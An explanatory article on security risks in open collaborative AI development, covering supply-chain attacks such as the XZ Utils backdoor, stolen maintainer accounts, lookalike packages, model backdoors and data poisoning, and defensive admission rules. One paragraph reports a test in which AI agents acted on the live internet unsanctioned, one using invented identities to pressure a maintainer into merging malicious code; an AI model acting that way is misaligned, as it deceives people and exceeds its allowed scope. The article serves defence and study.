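# Security risks of open collaborative AI development, including malicious contributors

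## What open AI projects accept from outsiders

In open collaborative AI development, people outside the organisation that runs a project help build AI models and the software and datasets around them. Companies, academics and hobbyists provide code, text, ratings or the use of their computers, and the project uses them to build something other people rely on. This creates a security risk because the people in charge often know a contributor only as an account name, and a malicious one can use the same channels as everyone else.

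*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) defines open collaboration as coordinated production that starts from a publicly available resource and releases its output back into that resource. This definition includes simple reuse, such as a company adapting a downloaded model without speaking to anyone. The narrower case, in which an outsider changes the product that everyone else receives, matters more for security.

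A company can train a model in private and then publish its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. Outsiders can study, alter or misuse their own copies, but they can't change the company's model. Linåker and colleagues call this approach "develop-then-release" and say that most open language models are made this way. Their exceptions include BigScience, which brought together more than 1,000 people from 66 countries to make the model BLOOM, and Marin, a Stanford project that develops its models through public proposals and code review. Marin invites anyone to try a new architecture, training algorithm, dataset or evaluation.

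Outsiders tend to reach an AI project through its data, evaluations and supporting software, while a small group controls the training run. When Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025, one person kept the run going on most days, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). A developer at EleutherAI, another community-led project, told Linåker and colleagues that outsiders rarely contribute to its training library because the work demands too much expertise. Judging the risk of an open project therefore requires knowing which channels it has opened, and to whom.

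### What outsiders supply

A contributor is anyone who offers code, data, model files, computing power or ratings to a project. A maintainer is a person with the right to accept those contributions.

Code is the most familiar contribution. The vLLM project, whose program runs trained language models and serves their answers to users, accepts a lot of it. Luu (2026) reports in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* that the project merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, about 64 a day, and that people install the program more than 5.6 million times a month. The May release notes for version 0.22.0 list 230 contributors, 63 of them new to the project (vLLM, 2026).

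Those figures leave out vLLM's dependencies, the packages it uses that other projects write and publish. Nearly all modern software has them. Luu describes tests that passed on a Monday and crashed that Wednesday, although nothing in vLLM's own code explained the failure. FlashInfer, one of the dependencies, had published a new version in between, and the build had picked it up automatically. The new version wasn't malicious, but it reached vLLM before anyone there had reviewed it. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) points out that each dependency also has its own contributors, maintainers and build process, so a project with hundreds of dependencies relies on the care of hundreds of other groups.

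Outsiders can contribute training data to open AI projects with or without an invitation. The BigScience community assembled a dataset, ROOTS, as well as a model. Many other projects start from Common Crawl, a vast public collection of web pages, and anyone who can put up a web page has some chance of getting text into it.

Ratings are human judgements of a model's answers. Developers use these ratings to rank models and to train them by rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer. SpeakLeash, the Polish foundation behind the Bielik models, runs a chat arena, a site where visitors compare answers and vote.

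A project can also start from another developer's model file. The innovation arm of the bank SCB built Typhoon, a family of Thai models, from the published weights of Mistral, Llama, Qwen and Gemma. An adapter is a much smaller file of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves. vLLM can load adapters alongside a full model, and its test suite covers LoRA, a common type of adapter.

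Computing power is the newest kind of contribution that open AI projects accept. Pluralis-8B, a language model from the company Pluralis Research, was trained in a 40-day run that anyone could join. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports 330 contributor machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Engineers who design such systems plan for the Byzantine worker, a participant who may send any result, including a deliberately false one. vLLM accepts computing power in a more limited form. Partner companies lend it machines for testing, a fleet that Luu values at millions of dollars a year. Because the lenders keep control of the hardware, vLLM doesn't need access to it but has to take the test results on trust, which is reasonable with a known chipmaker and would be much less so with a stranger.

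### The path of one code change

A change to vLLM starts as a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code that is open to review before a maintainer merges it. Automated tests have to run the proposed code, so a stranger's program may execute on the project's machines before anybody has read it closely. People have exploited this to mine cryptocurrency on free test machines. Since April 2021, GitHub, which hosts vLLM and most other open projects, has required somebody with write access to approve test runs for first-time contributors (GitHub, 2021). This approval is the first chance for a person to stop a bad change. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* instructs the approver to read the change first and to look hardest at edits to the files that control the automation.

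If the run goes ahead, a further limit applies. GitHub explained in an earlier post, from August 2020, that pull requests from a contributor's own copy of a project run with a read-only access token and without the project's secrets. An access token is a secret string that lets its holder act as a given user or program. The same post introduced a workaround for chores such as labelling, but Python's package managers now advise projects to avoid it.

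vLLM's *Governance Process* requires at least one committer, a maintainer with merge rights, to approve each change. It also asks the owners of the affected code to review the change, and any of them can object. But the five lead maintainers may merge trivial or urgent fixes directly, and may override failed tests that they judge unrelated to the change. These exceptions have legitimate uses in a project that merges 64 changes a day, but an attacker who took over a lead maintainer's account could use both. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of an industry framework for securing software supply chains, advises projects to remove exceptions to their review rules because attackers will look for them.

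Once a committer thinks a change is ready, the heavy tests run, drawn from a suite of 266 jobs. These tests catch accidental faults, but not all of them. Version 0.20.0, released in May 2026, had two faults, one of which broke a widely used model on certain hardware, and the team issued two emergency patches within days. The team has since added nightly checks of speed and accuracy. An attacker can get a fault past the tests more easily than someone who makes an honest mistake, because the tests are public and the attacker can write code that passes them.

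After a merge, an automated build system tests, packages and publishes the project's code. Every second Monday, vLLM's release manager picks the recent version with the cleanest test results, and the team holds the release back until a candidate passes every required check. Each release contains around 500 changes, so this stage tests the changes together rather than reviewing each one again. The build system is also a target, because someone who controls it can add behaviour that never appeared in any pull request. One defence is a provenance attestation, a signed record of where, how and from what source a file was built, which a user's software can compare with what it expected.

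The finished files go to a package registry (PyPI for Python), a public service from which developers install software. An attacker who holds a project's publishing token can skip every earlier step and upload a package directly, as criminals did in 2026 with LiteLLM, a popular tool for calling AI models. Registry staff can quarantine a bad package once they learn of it. According to figures from PyPI's only full-time safety engineer, cited in the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, and its small team closed 66 per cent of them within four hours and 92 per cent within a day.

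Users can still refuse a new release. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends using a lock file, which fixes the exact versions and checksums of everything a program installs, and waiting a few days before accepting anything new. Both measures help only people who set them up beforehand.

*Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (2022) identifies 107 types of attack and links them to 94 real incidents. Model files and datasets often go straight from an uploader's account to a public site such as Hugging Face, without a merge step. In *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source* (2024), the US cybersecurity agency CISA urged the operators of such sites to work towards the security principles that package registries had begun to adopt.

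### What attackers want, and who they are

Some attackers want the project to fail. A Byzantine worker can feed a training run false results until the model stops improving, and a vandal with merge rights can break a release. These attacks first harm the project itself, which loses time, money and its users' confidence.

Other attackers want the project to succeed because their targets are its users. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or data they already trust. The attacker may plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour in code or a trained model that the attacker can trigger. Another method is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. vLLM is installed 5.6 million times a month, so one bad release could reach many users before anybody noticed.

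Criminals may also join a project for the money, access or trust that membership brings. SLSA's *Real world examples of Supply Chain threats* includes a contractor at the cryptocurrency project SushiSwap who used repository access to redirect funds. Paying for honest work also tempts people to cheat. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on strangers' machines. The project rewarded participants for their computing, and the organisers had to score each submission partly to catch people who copied someone else's. Access can be more valuable than money. PyPI describes thieves who take tokens from one developer's machine, use them to infect that developer's packages, and collect more tokens from whoever installs those packages. A record of useful work also helps an attacker avoid suspicion. A contributor to XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux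 systems, spent about two years earning trust before hiding a backdoor in it in 2024.

The rights an attacker starts with matter more for choosing defences than the attacker's motive. An outsider can only propose changes, and has to fool a reviewer to get a malicious one accepted. Sock puppets, which are false identities that make one actor look like several, can help. One account can write a change while others praise it or complain about the delay. If two of the accounts have review rights, the attacker can approve their own code.

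A trusted insider doesn't need such deception. Requiring a second person's approval will stop a lone insider, but two who collude can defeat it, and the only remedy SLSA offers is adding more or senior reviewers. Protesters have often been insiders too. In 2022 the maintainers of two JavaScript packages, Colors and node-ipc, sabotaged their own work without stealing anything or deceiving a reviewer. One was angry at companies that used his work for free, and the other was protesting Russia's invasion of Ukraine. People who install a package have to decide whether they trust its producer.

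Someone who steals a trusted person's account gains all of that person's access, so vetting the person does not protect against this attack. Protection has to come from technical defences, such as hardware login keys and tokens that expire quickly.

State agents use all of these routes and differ from other attackers mainly in patience and budget. The US government blamed Russian intelligence for the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which intruders tampered with the build system. Many people suspect that a state was also behind the XZ Utils backdoor, but nobody has proved it, and a maintainer reviewing a pull request can rarely tell whether it comes from a state agent.

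Malicious contributions can now come from AI agents that nobody told to attack a project. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests in July 2026 in which AI agents had to solve a security puzzle. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The testers had never told the agent to deceive anybody. The maintainer refused the change. AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters and allowed open internet access, so the incident shows that such conduct can happen, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

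### Reading code and reading weights

A maintainer who opens a pull request sees the lines that changed, and a competent programmer can usually work out from them what the program will now do. This review can fail, and SLSA states that it does not address a change that "looks benign but is actually malicious". But the changed code is visible, so a second reader may spot what the first one missed.

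Reviewers cannot read a model file as they would code. Pluralis-8B consists of 8.6 billion numbers, with no line specifying what the model will do when a particular phrase appears. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, by Verma and Patel of Trend Micro, describes the difference between a clean model and a backdoored one as a subtle change in those numbers. Trend Micro sells protection against such attacks, but the classic demonstration came from academics. Their 2017 image classifier, BadNet, recognised stop signs correctly unless a yellow square appeared on one. SLSA advises having the review tool display an altered picture, since a reviewer cannot judge its raw data, but no code-review tool can display a set of weights as a list of the behaviours they produce.

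Some model files contain ordinary malicious code that runs when a user loads them, and scanners can search for it. To check for malicious behaviour in the weights themselves, reviewers mainly have to run the model and observe its output. This only covers the inputs they try, which may not include the trigger the attacker chose. A test of mathematical reasoning, like those vLLM runs each night, would expose a model that had become worse overall but would most likely miss one that misbehaves only in response to a single odd phrase.

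Text is legible, so a person could in principle read the training data instead, but Pluralis-8B was trained on 500 billion tokens, or word fragments. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 2,850 years to read it all without a break.

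## How open-source projects have been compromised

Attacks on ordinary open-source software began long before anyone built AI models in the open. AI projects depend on that software and use the same hosting sites and package registries, so past attacks are a reasonable guide to what they should expect. Attackers have mostly used five routes. Some spend months or years earning a maintainer's trust, and some take over a project that its owner no longer maintains. Others steal a maintainer's account or access token. Many upload lookalikes, malicious packages that pass for real ones, usually by having a similar name. Occasionally the rightful maintainer sabotages the project.

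Slowly earning maintainers' trust is the best-known way to infiltrate a project because of XZ Utils, but attackers more often get into established projects with stolen access.

### How attackers first got in

*A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* (Valsorda, 2025) counts 18 compromises by how the attacker first gained unauthorised access. Valsorda, a professional open-source maintainer, included every compromise he could find from those two years, except lookalike packages and attacks on applications that no other software depends on.

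| How the attacker first got in | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing a maintainer | 5 | chalk and debug, two JavaScript packages |
| Abusing automation that ran with the project's privileges | 5 | Ultralytics, an image-recognition library |
| Using an exposed long-lived token | 2, plus 3 uncertain | Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading worm |
| Receiving control from the owner | 2, plus 1 uncertain | XZ Utils |
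| Claiming a lapsed web domain or abandoned username | 1 | MavenGate |

One incident appears in two rows of the table because its cause is unclear. Seven of the 18 incidents began with a phished maintainer or an exposed token, and up to three more may have. In most of the automation cases, the attackers used a GitHub feature meant for chores such as labelling pull requests. It lets a stranger's pull request trigger a program with access to the project's secrets, even if nobody merges the request.

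No attacker in this sample compromised a project by persuading a reviewer to merge malicious code from an outsider. The best-known attempt to do that, the "hypocrite commits" sent to the Linux kernel, was an academic experiment. A project that focuses only on vetting newcomers would therefore remain vulnerable to the more common attacks.

The sample is small and reflects one person's reading of public reports. In April 2026 Valsorda moved one incident from the handover group to the automation group after better information came out. Each incident counts once, regardless of how much harm it did. The figures are enough to show that stolen access and unsafe automation are common, but not to estimate any project's yearly risk.

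### Stolen accounts

On 31 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript package that programs use to fetch data over the web. The attacker had taken over the lead maintainer's account on npm, the main JavaScript registry. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) reports that the attacker got the account by deceiving the maintainer, and that npm removed the malicious versions within three hours. People download axios more than 100 million times a week, or about 1.8 million times every three hours, although many of those downloads would have fetched older versions. Google's security teams helped affected customers in 13 countries.

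Attacks in which someone publishes malicious releases with stolen credentials tend to be short. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 of these attacks from 2018 to 2026, including the one on LiteLLM. In six, the attacker held the maintainer's whole registry account, and in the other six only a publishing token. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. One likely reason is that the real maintainer is still around and can say that a release isn't theirs.

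A package registry treats an upload as genuine if it comes with the right credentials, so an attacker who steals a maintainer's login can publish malicious code under the maintainer's name. Some common forms of two-step login don't protect against phishing. The maintainer of chalk and debug had set up one-time codes, but an attacker still stole the account using an email with the words "Update 2FA Now". An attacker who tricks the owner into typing a one-time code on a fake page can use the code before it expires.

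AI software is already among the targets. From February to May 2026, a group known as TeamPCP compromised packages on several registries, mostly to steal more credentials. Vanderlee and Carrera report that Google's responders saw the group try to move from compromised AI software into victims' wider networks. The group then sold the stolen data or worked with extortion gangs.

### Lookalikes and misleading totals

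An attacker can upload a lookalike of a project without access to the real one. In the simplest version, the attacker registers a misspelling of the project's name and waits for somebody to type it by mistake.

In another version, which *Open Source, Open Threats* (2025) calls dependency confusion, the attacker uploads a public package with the same name as a component that the victim normally gets from elsewhere. This happened to PyTorch, the library most AI researchers use to train models. In late December 2022, although no contributor or maintainer had done anything wrong, some people who installed its test builds received a malicious package from PyPI instead of the component that PyTorch's developers supplied.

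Lookalike packages are easy to make, and they make up most of the totals that security companies publish. *Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs* (2026) cites the company Sonatype's count of more than 1.2 million malicious packages across four registries. Vanderlee and Carrera cite figures from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, showing that the number of malicious packages identified rose by 1,444 per cent from 2024 to 2025. A maintainer therefore can't use these figures to judge how likely a malicious contributor is.

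An older sample, checked by hand, gives a better idea of what such totals contain. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* examined 174 malicious packages published between 2015 and 2019 and found that 61 per cent imitated the name of an existing package. Ninety per cent belonged to clusters, groups of packages that shared code or depended on one another. The largest cluster had 36 packages, uploaded in two bursts of 15 and 30 minutes. A count of packages would treat these as 36 attacks, although they were probably one campaign.

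The researchers had identified 469 malicious packages but could obtain only 174, because registries delete malware once they find it. The sample is itself biased, since it includes 90 per cent of the known cases from the Ruby registry but 29 per cent of those from npm. The 61 per cent figure is therefore a rough guide, and the proportion today may be different.

Counting only established packages removes most of the lookalikes but still overstates the number of separate attacks. Santos-Grueiro went through every npm malware advisory from April 2023 to September 2026 and kept only packages with a history of apparently clean releases before the attack. This left 1,654 packages, about 0.14 per cent of Sonatype's total of 1.2 million, though the two counts cover different registries and periods. They came from just 33 incidents, 17 of which were waves, in which attackers hit at least three packages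 in quick succession, as a worm does. The incident count is a more useful measure of how often attackers break into real projects than Sonatype's total, but it covers only npm and only attacks that somebody noticed.

### Patient infiltration: XZ Utils

XZ Utils was a small project with a very large number of users. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009, mostly alone and without pay. On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a harmless patch that added a file of editor settings. More small patches followed, and Collin merged the first of them in February 2022 (Cox, 2024, *Timeline of the xz open source attack*). The patches were useful and appear sound even in hindsight. The project could check the quality of a contributor's work but not the contributor's identity or intentions.

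The pressure on Collin began in April 2022. An account called Jigar Kumar complained that Jia Tan's patches were being ignored, although Collin had already accepted four of them. A second account, Dennis Ens, asked whether a related project was still maintained. In June, Kumar wrote that "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer". Collin answered that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and reminded the mailing list that the project was an unpaid hobby. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over the project. On 29 June, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

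Kumar and Ens were probably sock puppets. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data. But Collin had no easy way to tell an invented user from a real one. Their complaints were plausible because he was behind, and nobody else in the project had the standing to tell him he could ignore the complaints.

By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release, version 5.4.2. Jia Tan also became a contact for bug reports, including those from Google's free automated testing service, and later gained control of the project's web page. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, classified every line that Jia Tan changed and found more documentation and translation than program code. Such work keeps an account looking active without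 attracting much scrutiny. They also say that Jia Tan created the project's organisation on GitHub, whereas Cox says Jia Tan joined it in October 2022. Adding a second maintainer should have meant that two people checked each release, but Jia Tan took over the job and could publish alone.

The groundwork for the backdoor began in June 2023, when an account called Hans Jansen sent patches that let XZ choose the fastest version of a function at start-up. Collin reworked them and Jia Tan merged them. The backdoor later used this mechanism to take control before an operating system protection took effect. In July, Jia Tan switched the feature off in Google's automated tests, with a plausible technical excuse. Both changes could have been innocent, and a reviewer who checked only whether the code worked would have approved them. Nobody has established whether Jansen was part of the plot.

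On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added the backdoor, hidden inside compressed test files. Testing a compression program requires damaged and unusual sample files, and the project's notes had long explained that many of them had no readable source. Code review failed because reviewers had no readable source to check. The new files came without a matching test, but this wasn't a clear warning because the project's test script automatically picked up any file in that folder.

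The files did nothing until a build script unpacked the hidden code and inserted it into the program. The malicious version of that script existed only in the release archive, which Jia Tan published as version 5.6.0 the next day, so reading the public repository would not have revealed it. Release archives normally contain some generated files that the repository lacks, so an extra script didn't look odd. Jia Tan's signature on the archive confirmed only that it came from Jia Tan. Rebuilding the archive from the repository and comparing the two would have exposed the script, but no one did this before the distributions accepted the release.

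The attack targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ, but Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions had modified it to load a system library that in turn loaded XZ. The compromised version of XZ could then let an attacker with the right secret key run commands on an affected server without logging in. OpenSSH's developers could not have found the weakness by inspecting their code, because only the modified copies loaded XZ.

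On 4 March, users of Red Hat's distributions began to see errors from Valgrind, an automated tool that looks for mistakes in how a program uses memory. The errors pointed to the backdoor's entry point. Fedora's packagers reported them to Jia Tan, the maintainer responsible for investigating them, who was also the attacker. Jia Tan published a false fix on 8 March, then replaced the malicious files the next day on the pretext that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 followed.

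Linux distributions decide what software to ship, so they were the last check before the backdoor reached ordinary users. Debian put XZ Utils 5.6.0 into its development version two days after the release, and Fedora included the backdoored code in a beta. In late March, Hans Jansen reappeared to ask Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and several unknown accounts supported the request. Debian adopted it on 27 March. The packagers had the usual reasons to trust it, since it was an official release from a recognised maintainer.

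Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the xz backdoor because it slowed down SSH logins. He wasn't a security researcher and hadn't been looking for a backdoor. Freund (2024), *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes logins on a Debian test system that used far too much processor time, with failed logins taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund had also seen the Valgrind errors, and at first suspected that only Debian's copy was compromised. He told Debian privately on 28 March and published a warning the next day, almost five weeks after the first compromised release.

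Debian immediately returned to an older version, then stopped its build machines to reinstall them in case the malware had spread there. GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts and restored Collin's on 2 April. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

Collin then had to review Jia Tan's contributions. In May, Tukaani, the project behind XZ Utils, published the review notes, which mark most changes as fine and point out ordinary mistakes in others. Eight commits, or recorded sets of changes, were malicious. Tukaani's *xz backdoor* explains that the project left the malicious files in its public history because they are harmless without the missing script. Clean releases came out on 29 May, two months after the discovery. In August 2025, the security company Binarly still found old copies of the backdoor in at least 35 ready-made Linux images on the public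 site Docker Hub.

The attack took two years and five months, and Jia Tan spent most of that time helping the project. Infiltration of this kind takes more time and effort than phishing, which may need only one convincing email. It is most likely to be worth the effort when valuable software depends on a small project with tired maintainers, and some of the packages that AI projects use fit this description.

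### Taking over a neglected project

Sometimes an attacker can get control of a project just by asking. In 2018 the developer of event-stream, a JavaScript package, no longer wanted to maintain it. According to *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, the alleged attacker, a stranger, became its owner simply by offering to take over. At the time, about 1,600 other packages used event-stream, and people downloaded it an average of 1.5 million times a week.

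The malicious code arrived in a separate package, flatmap-stream, which the new owner added as a dependency of event-stream. Most people who received it were never affected, because the attacker had encrypted the payload using the description of one particular package as the key, so it could be decrypted only inside that package. There it checked the balance of a cryptocurrency wallet. Anyone who tested event-stream in another program would have seen it behave normally.

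The failure occurred when event-stream changed owners. The old owner had no duty to investigate the new one, and the many projects that relied on event-stream had no say. After the transfer, the new owner's releases were as official as the old owner's. XZ Utils had a period of shared control in which Collin might have noticed something wrong, but event-stream did not.

An attacker can also take over a project without dealing with its maintainers. In the MavenGate case in Valsorda's survey, the weak point was expired web domains and discarded GitHub usernames, which still carried the right to publish certain packages. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* includes rpc-websocket, an abandoned npm package whose takeover by an attacker went unreported for 1,216 days. With no active maintainer, there was probably nobody to notice an unauthorized release.

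### Sabotage by the owner

In March 2022, the maintainer of node-ipc added destructive code to the package to protest the war in Ukraine. JavaScript programs use node-ipc to pass messages to one another, and *Open Source, Open Threats* reports that it is downloaded more than 600,000 times a week. Versions 10.1.1 and 10.1.2 estimated a computer's location and overwrote files with heart symbols on machines in Russia and Belarus. The maintainer removed this code in version 10.1.3. About a week after the first attack, he added a milder protest that left a text file on the user's desktop.

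The rightful owner controlled the node-ipc account, so even a perfect record of where the files came from would have confirmed that they were authentic. The damage spread to people who had never heard of node-ipc, including some users of the web framework Vue.js, which depended on it without fixing an exact version. Requiring two people to approve each release would have helped, but an owner who works alone has no second person to approve it.

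Owner sabotage seems to be rare. None of Valsorda's 18 incidents involved it, although he left out packages that were malicious by intent, which might have excluded some cases. Owner sabotage is a smaller worry than phishing for a project with several active maintainers and a shared release process. The risk is greater in small dependencies that one person controls.

### What the record leaves out

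Valsorda's count of two or three handovers among 18 incidents is a minimum, because successful infiltrators remain undetected, whereas stolen accounts are usually discovered within hours. Any count of malicious code approved by reviewers is also a minimum, since it omits code that no one has questioned after approval.

The known cases give little reason to think that any others would have been found. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) examine XZ and earlier backdoors, including one that intruders added to the programming language PHP in 2021 after breaking into its code server. They conclude that only luck and manual review stopped these attacks. If the XZ backdoor had been half a second faster, Freund might have had no reason to investigate, and major releases from Red Hat and Debian were only weeks away.

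Some signs suggest that XZ was not the only target. In April 2024 two open-source foundations warned that strangers had made similar attempts to become maintainers of JavaScript projects. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (Yan, Luo et al., 2026) scored 66 high-priority Debian packages for features that would help an attacker repeat the XZ method. The most common weakness was in how the projects were run, a category that includes lax review and easy promotion to maintainer. These scores measure opportunity, so an exposed project may never have had a malicious contributor.

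Even when people discover an attack, they may never learn how it began. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* could not determine the exact method behind most infections of existing packages, often because the evidence had been deleted. Three of Valsorda's 18 causes are still uncertain.

The evidence for who carried out these attacks is weaker still. Google has attributed the axios attack to a North Korean group after analysing the malware it installed. In the XZ case, investigators have had little to go on beyond Jia Tan's writing and the times of the commits. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, Colomar (2024) searched the project's history for clues to an employer. The next day, Bachmeyer (2024) replied that Jia Tan seemed to be three hours behind universal time, not three hours ahead as a popular theory held, because the busiest hours began at nine in the morning in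 that zone. In review notes, Collin gives ordinary explanations for some of the odd time zones, such as one maintainer recording a change in the other's name by agreement.

*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues, 2025) measured features of Jia Tan's writing on GitHub, such as sentence length and punctuation, and used a program to sort the messages into groups. Two groups fitted best, which might mean that two people shared the account. But one person can also write differently when announcing a release than when arguing about a bug, and this kind of program will divide almost any collection of messages into groups. The security researcher Dave Aitel thought the operation resembled the work of APT29, a group associated with Russian foreign intelligence, but the resemblance is weak evidence that APT29 was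 responsible.

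## Deciding whom to trust with a project

Lasse Collin gave Jia Tan control over XZ Utils without knowing who was behind the name, and nobody has established it since. Most maintainers know just as little about most of their contributors, but they still have to decide whether to consider each person's contributions at all, and whether to let that person merge changes or publish releases.

A project can be generous about whose proposed changes it considers, because a change doesn't reach users until a maintainer accepts it. Deciding who can publish releases needs much more care, because someone who can publish alone can reach every user at once without anyone else in the project having to look at the release first.

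*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting at which 12 people from six US government agencies discussed the grounds for trusting the people who develop software. Buyers of proprietary software know the vendor but can't see how the vendor works, whereas anyone can inspect open-source work, but the names on it may not show who did it. An open project can judge contributors by their reputation or try to find out who they are. It can also limit what any one person can do, which reduces how much it needs to trust them.

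### Rules for admission and promotion

Projects use five main rules, often in combination.

| Rule | Main cost | Attackers it stops | Attackers it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may propose changes, under any name | Reviewers' time | None by itself | Anyone whose change passes review |
| An existing member vouches for each newcomer | Excludes good people without contacts | Throwaway accounts | Infiltrators who befriend a member |
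| Members check each newcomer's identity | Travel, delay and loss of privacy | One person collecting several memberships | People with forged or borrowed papers |
| Members elect people on past work | Months of waiting | Anyone in a hurry | Anyone willing to do good work first |
| Two maintainers approve each change or release | Delay, and the need for a second maintainer | A lone insider, or the thief of one account | Two accounts under one attacker's control |

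Debian, a Linux distribution run by volunteers, requires an existing developer to recommend each applicant. Existing developers also sign the applicant's cryptographic key, normally after meeting in person and looking at an identity document. Debian then tests the applicant's technical skill and knowledge of its procedures. The signed key lets Debian link later uploads to one person, but applicants who live far from any developer may have to travel or wait to get their key signed.

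The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, promotes people for their past work. Each project's committee votes on who gets merge rights and on each release, which needs at least three committee members in favour. Jia Tan would probably have won merge rights this way, since the early patches were sound and useful. The release vote would have been harder to pass, although the voters would have found the backdoor only if they had compared the release archive with the repository.

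A two-maintainer minimum can mean that two people must hold merge rights, or that two people must approve each change and release. XZ Utils met the first standard, and Jia Tan still published releases alone. That standard might even help an infiltrator, because a tired maintainer who has to find a second person may take the first volunteer. Joint approval is much stronger. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) reports that a participant at an industry meeting proposed it to avoid depending on any single person.

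Small projects may not have a second maintainer to review every change. They probably get the most security for their effort by accepting proposals from anyone, promoting people slowly, and finding a second person to approve at least the releases. That person could come from a company or another project that depends on the software. Releases are much less frequent than changes, so the extra work is limited.

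### Warning signs

In April 2024, two weeks after Freund's discovery, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, published advice on recognising a takeover attempt. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* (Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) describes an attempt that had just failed. OpenJS received a series of similar emails under different names, with overlapping email addresses. The senders wanted OpenJS to update a popular project to fix critical vulnerabilities, but didn't say which ones. They also wanted to become maintainers, despite having done little for the project. OpenJS gave them no access, and noticed a similar pattern at two projects it didn't host.

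The foundations asked maintainers to watch for eight signs:

- Little-known people pursue a maintainer in a friendly but persistent and aggressive way.
- A newcomer asks to become a maintainer.
- Other unknown people, who may be sock puppets, endorse the newcomer.
- A pull request includes binary files that people can't read.
- Source code is deliberately obscure or hard to understand.
- Security problems become gradually worse, perhaps starting with a small change to see who notices.
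- A change departs from the project's usual way of building and publishing its software.
- Somebody creates false urgency, especially to shorten a review or get around a safeguard.

The XZ Utils case showed most of these signs, but they are easier to recognize in hindsight because some had plausible innocent explanations at the time. One sign alone is weak evidence, but several together are a good reason to delay a promotion, which does little harm to an honest contributor.

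The OpenJS attempt was also much cruder than the one on XZ Utils. The people behind it asked for control before they had done any useful work, whereas Jia Tan did the work first. The list is probably better at catching attackers who ask for control before contributing.

Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam also advise maintainers to notice when an exchange leaves them feeling inadequate, because attackers exploit maintainers' sense of duty. They recommend having a second person review even a maintainer's own pull requests and regularly checking who holds merge rights. They concede that these practices won't stop a persistent attacker, and call support for maintainers the main deterrent.

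### Searching contribution records for infiltrators

In *Beneath the Mask*, Nealon (2025), a security engineer at the code-hosting company GitLab, tried to detect people like Jia Tan automatically. Nealon collected public contribution records from XZ Utils and 19 comparable projects and put them in a graph database, which stores people, changes and projects as linked points. Nealon could then search for patterns that other writers had noticed in Jia Tan's record.

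Nealon first searched for newcomers who had merged their own pull requests without anyone else reviewing them. Of 1,996 people who had opened a pull request, 40 had done this at least once, 19 of them for the first time within 24 months of their first contribution. Removing people who had started more than four years earlier left seven, and removing cases with odd dates left four.

Jia Tan was one of the four and self-merged a pull request after 10 months. The other three appeared legitimate. One had become the main maintainer of PCRE2, a text-matching library, after meeting the previous maintainer in person. Another was a long-term contributor whose earlier work was under an email address that the search hadn't connected to the account. The third used an email address at the project maintainer's company.

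The second search looked for people who had written a large share of a project's commits in a short part of its history. Jia Tan had written 17.4 per cent of XZ's commits while active for 12.5 per cent of its history. Nealon chose looser limits, more than 5 per cent of commits and less than 20 per cent of the history, so that the search might catch somebody earlier. After the same four-year filter, it again found Jia Tan and three people with legitimate roles. One of the three, the new PCRE2 maintainer, had also matched the first search, so the two searches produced five false alarms in all. Flagging only people who matched both searches would still have included that maintainer.

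The first search could have raised a warning in time, because Jia Tan's first self-merge was in December 2022, 14 months before the backdoor. But Nealon chose the criteria after studying the XZ case and then tested them on the same case, so the result doesn't show how many other infiltrators the criteria would catch.

Five false alarms in 19 ordinary projects would mean about 260 in 1,000 similar ones. Somebody would have to look into the background of each person flagged, and probably very few would be malicious. Nealon warns investigators not to presume malice, because people have legitimate reasons to use an alias or to have little presence elsewhere online.

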